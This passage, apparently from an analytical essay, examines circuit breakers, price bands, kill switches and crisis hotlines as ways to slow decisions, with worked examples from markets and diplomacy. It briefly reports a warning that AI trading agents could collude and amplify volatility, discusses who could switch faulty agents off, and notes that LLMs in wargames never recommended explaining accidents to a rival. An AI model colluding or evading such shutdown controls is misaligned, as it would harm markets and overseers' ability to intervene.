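Specialists also misjudge how much weight to give AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. On average, the predictions did not make their diagnoses more accurate, and the radiologists took longer when they had them. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. AI advice can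 therefore slow decisions without making them much more accurate.

The effect of distrust compounds when several people must approve a warning in turn. Suppose a warning must get past five officials to reach the minister, and each independently accepts 90 percent of sound warnings and half of false ones. Only about 59 percent of sound warnings would reach the minister, along with about 3 percent of false ones. Whether this steadies the ministry depends on whether a needless reaction or a missed chance to act early is the greater danger.

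Under pressure, people can also misread accurate data from a machine. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and expected an attack. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

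Officials who are unsure what to do may ask for another analysis. If each analysis takes ten hours, a minister might order one and spend half an hour reading it, so the decision takes 10.5 hours. If each analysis takes one hour, she might order ten in succession, each with a slightly different question, and spend half an hour reading each one, so the decision takes 15 hours. The extra analyses are worthwhile if they bring in new evidence, such as an embassy report. If they only rephrase the same information, the minister may become more confident without knowing any more, and the situation may have changed by the time she acts.

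## Circuit breakers, kill switches and hotlines: slowing decisions on purpose

Some safeguards exist only to slow institutions down, while reviews and committee meetings do so as a side effect. A circuit breaker halts or slows trading when prices move too far too fast. A kill switch shuts down one program or every program a firm is running. A hotline lets two governments talk before they react to each other.

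### What a pause can and can't do

Suppose traders react to one another once a minute with a loop gain of 1.21, so a disturbance grows by 21% each minute. A false report starts them selling, and officials need ten minutes to deny it. Without a halt, the disturbance grows to 6.7 times its original size by then. If the exchange halts trading after three minutes, the disturbance stays at 1.8 times until the denial arrives, and trading resumes with everyone knowing the report was false.

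A halt also lets slower participants return. A pension fund may need several minutes to notice a low price, check it and approve a purchase. If orders to buy double during the halt, each sale moves the price half as far, and the loop gain drops from 1.21 to about 0.6. The five-second halt of 2010 may have helped this way. But if the bad news is true and no buyers come back, the gain is still 1.21 when trading resumes, and the price keeps falling.

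Halts can also spread a fall to other markets, because investors who need cash today and can't sell the halted shares have to sell something else. They leave traders in linked markets without a current price, so those traders' corrections rely on older information.

### The US rules and their first tests

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but the flash crash of 2010 was too small to trigger them. The current rules took effect in 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20 percent rule applies.

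Price bands, which the exchanges phased in from the same year, limit how far the price of an individual stock or fund can move in one round of reactions. They keep each price within a set distance of its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, that distance is 5 percent during most of the day. If a price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock or fund stops for five minutes.

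On August 24, 2015, worries about China's economy sent the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 percent, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The price bands, which were twice as wide as usual just after the opening, halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds.

Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning many of the underlying stocks had opened late or were also paused, so arbitrageurs could not reliably value the baskets or protect themselves against losses, and many stayed out. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly fell more than 40 percent, far more than the stocks it held.

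The bands also slowed the recovery, because they limit rises as well as falls. For example, if a fund worth $95 has dropped to $60, a 10 percent band lets it rise only to $66 before trading pauses. If each reopening starts from the edge of the last band, trading has to pause four times, for a total of 20 minutes, before the price can get back to $95. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions so that the allowed price range widens if buyers and sellers are still far apart.

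The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 triggered the 7 percent rule on four days. The S&P 500 ended three of those days lower than at the halt, including March 16, when it closed down 12 percent. On the fourth, March 18, it recovered somewhat and closed down 5 percent. The index never reached the 13 percent threshold, and trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt.

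The halts did not end the crash, and could not have been expected to, because the pandemic was real. Share prices reached their lowest point on March 23, the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds and mortgage securities as needed. A halt gives buyers time to return, but a central bank can buy securities itself, which can help even if other buyers stay away.

### The rush to sell before a halt

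The main argument against circuit breakers is that people who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull prices toward it.

An investor plans to sell some shares within the next hour. Selling at once would cost her an extra 0.5 percent, because hurried orders get worse prices. Getting caught in a trading halt would cost her 4 percent, because she needs the money today. She should therefore sell at once if the chance of a halt within the hour is above 12.5 percent.

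That chance depends on how far away the threshold is. If prices move at random, with a typical change of *σ* over an hour, the chance of reaching a threshold at distance *D* within that hour is

$$2\,\Phi(-D/\sigma),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. On a bad day *σ* might be 2 percent. With the threshold 6 points away, the chance is only 0.3 percent, so the investor can wait. At 2 points it is 32 percent, so she sells. Others reason the same way, and their sales bring the threshold closer, which gives still more people a reason to hurry. The rush then works like a run on a fund.

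These distances are the gaps between the first two thresholds in the US rules and in the rules that China introduced in January 2016.

| | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall that triggers the first halt | 7% | 5% |
| Length of the first halt | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Next threshold | 13% | 7% |
| What happens there | Another 15-minute halt | Trading ends for the day |

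China's rules took effect on January 4, the first trading day of the year. That afternoon the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index fell another 2 percentage points within about six minutes, and the market closed for the day. On January 7 the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the opening, and the market closed about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rules that evening and acknowledged that they had produced some magnet effect.

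Investors had other reasons to sell besides the rules. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell by about 5 percent on January 11, when the halts were no longer in force. But the speed of the second fall on both days fits the model well. The designers could also have expected frequent halts, given how often Chinese share prices had moved by more than 5 percent in 2015.

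Economists had predicted the problem long before. Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders may sell earlier when they fear a halt, which can make prices more volatile and the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues find a similar effect with a different cause. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell some of them as the threshold approaches, because they couldn't sell during a halt.

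The evidence from real markets is less consistent. A study of Taiwan's daily price limits found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but it found only weak signs of this near the lower one. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect before the four trading halts of March 2020, but three of those halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time for one to develop.

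AI analysis could strengthen the magnet effect, because a program can recalculate the chance of a halt every second and sell as soon as that chance passes 12.5 percent. Exchanges could make the threshold harder to predict, but investors would then know less about when they can get their money out. Setting the thresholds far apart avoids that drawback.

### Who would switch off the trading agents?

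In *Agents of change*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra in June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails like "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She posed this as a question for research, not a firm proposal. The simulations that the Bank of England is running with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore it, along with a gentler alternative she mentioned, building public policy goals into AI agents' objectives.

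Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, published an article on AI on September 30. The trade publication Central Banking covered it under the title *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). The passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) are more general. Bailey wants developers' models tested before and after release so that "intervention is both possible and effective", and he thinks formal regulation may follow later. In those passages, he worries about models that improve themselves and doesn't mention halting trades.

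Neither official has said who would press the switch. Trading firms are the obvious candidates, and since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. But staff may not know what to switch off. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, staff removed new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

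A firm also sees only its own agents. If a hundred banks' agents all sell for similar reasons, each bank may find that its own agent is working as intended. An exchange or regulator could see the combined selling, but exchanges don't run the agents, and a regulator usually has no power outside its own country. An AI company could cut off all its customers at once, but that would include those whose agents were buying.

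Deciding which markets a switch should cover is just as difficult. US halts cover shares and the futures and options based on them, but currencies and government bonds trade largely between dealers, so no exchange could stop all trading in them. If a switch covered only shares, agents could sell bonds instead.

An ordinary circuit breaker reacts to a fall in price, whatever its cause, but a switch meant for faulty AI requires someone to decide within minutes that AI is at fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats circuit breakers as a control problem in which the controller has only partial information about the system. A regulator, for instance, can see prices and orders but not the agents' reasons for trading.

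Shutting down trading agents by mistake could do damage. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that these agents could amplify volatility, collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. If agents come to provide much of the market's liquidity, switching them off removes buyers as well as sellers. Suppose a shutdown prevents a further fall of 5 percent if the agents are faulty, but causes a fall of 3 percent if they are not. The regulator should then shut them down only if the chance of a fault is above 3/(3 + 5), or about 38 percent.

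### Why different selling rules helped more than different models

Regulators could also prevent agents from all selling at once. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested several ways to do this in a simulated market where AI agents manage households' savings. The market has 20 US stocks, with price histories assembled from real returns between 1990 and 2022.

Each agent's forecasts of which stocks will do well are partly common to all AI models, partly from the agent's model provider, and partly specific to the client. Separately, automatic rules limit the client's risk. Half of the agents sell shares when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent of them halve the client's shareholdings after a loss of 15 percent.

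Kohli measured extreme losses by how large a fall the agents' own trading caused in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When agents managed 5 percent of the market, this fall was at least 1.4 percent. The table shows how different interventions changed it.

| Measure | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | No measurable change |
| More personal advice for each client | +6% |
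| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A moderate cap on the agents' total trading in stress | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk limits | −52% |
| The last three measures together | −63% |

An agent's views mostly determine which shares it owns, and its risk rules determine how much money it keeps in shares overall. If 100 agents dislike banks and each moves $10 from bank shares to drug companies, bank shares fall and drug company shares rise, but the market as a whole hardly moves. If a risk rule then requires each agent to cut its shares from $60 to $30, together they sell $3,000 of shares without buying others to offset the sales. Making the agents disagree about banks would not reduce those sales.

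Adding providers would also not remove the views that all models share, which Ross and colleagues measured as a variance floor. But similar views matter more when there is only one asset. In their simulation, agents that thought the asset was overpriced could only swap it for cash, so similar views moved the whole market.

Having a diversity of providers still protects against a fault at one of them. When Kohli fed false pessimistic information to a provider that served 80 percent of agents, the market fell by about 1.05 percent. The same error at one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19 percent. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of how many there were. The three measures that act on automated selling roughly halved that fall.

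The best measure depended on the rule that triggered the selling. Giving agents different risk limits worked best against selling triggered by volatility, because all agents respond to the same volatility and slower trading can't change a signal that comes mainly from the wider economy. Slower trading worked best against the rule that halves a client's shares after a loss, because each sale is large enough to cause further losses and more sales, and spreading it out weakens that effect.

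The results also suggest a limited role for circuit breakers. Used alone, the tightest cap on the agents' trading reduced extreme losses by 59 percent, but it took effect on more than half of all days. A looser cap, combined with slower trading and varied limits, took effect on fewer than one day in a hundred.

The losses were large mostly because so many agents sold at the same time, not because a disturbance kept growing. Kohli estimated a loop gain of only 0.06, even in a harsher version of the market where all agents had automatic risk rules and large sales moved prices more. Year-round volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent even when agents managed 15 percent of the market, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the danger.

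Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three measures in place. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the market's lowest point slightly higher, because they sold early and bought again before prices hit bottom.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not LLMs, and no other investors look for bargains when the agents sell. The size of the benefit also depends on how many agents Kohli assumed would use automatic selling rules. Real LLMs might be negative about shares in general more often than these agents were, which would make their views more dangerous.

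### Pausing a crisis between states

An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but no authority can halt two rival armies that way. Governments have to agree on ways to slow a crisis and then choose to use them during one.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, translate and deliver. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried text rather than speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

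During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the US ship *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft toward it from carriers in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership what the aircraft were for. Without that message, Soviet officers might have taken them for an American entry into the war. A hotline leaves both sides free to act, but it can weaken each side's reaction to the other and so lower the loop gain.

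Under notification agreements, states tell each other about military activities in advance. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range ballistic missiles. European states agreed to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead. Operators of warning systems can treat an expected launch differently from an unexpected one, as long as the notice reaches them. Norway announced its scientific rocket before the 1995 launch, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews.

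These arrangements also fail when one side doesn't use them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. A government that uses AI in a crisis could require it to recommend immediately explaining every accident to the rival, which none of the LLMs in Payne's wargames did.

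Promises to keep people in nuclear decisions only weakly limit how fast those decisions are made. The United States, Britain and France made such a promise in 2022, and the United States and China agreed on one in 2024, but Russia joined neither. A person needs some time to read a warning and decide, but these commitments set no minimum time. Rivals also can't inspect each other's software and procedures to see whether human approval is a real check or a formality.

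A pause is hardest to agree on when the side that waits may lose by it. Imagine two governments that can each hold their forces still for a day or keep preparing for war. If both hold still, each gains 10, because they have time to find out that an alarm was false. If only one does, it loses 20 and the other gains 5. If neither does, both get 0. A government that puts the chance of its rival holding still at *r* should do the same only if

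$$10r - 20(1-r) > 5r,$$

which means that *r* must be above 80 percent. A trader in a market-wide halt doesn't face this problem, because nobody else can trade either.

An agreed pause can also set off a rush before it starts. In August 2006 the United Nations Security Council called for an end to the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Israel pushed more troops into Lebanon in the days before the ceasefire took effect. Fear of a similar rush has held back proposals to store nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, which would add hours or days to any launch. Critics object that in a crisis both sides might race to put the warheads back, and the faster side could be tempted to strike first.

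Second-strike forces make waiting safer, as they do when a government is deciding whether to strike first. If they cut a government's loss from 20 to 2 when it waits and its rival does not, the government needs to be only 29 percent sure that its rival will wait too.
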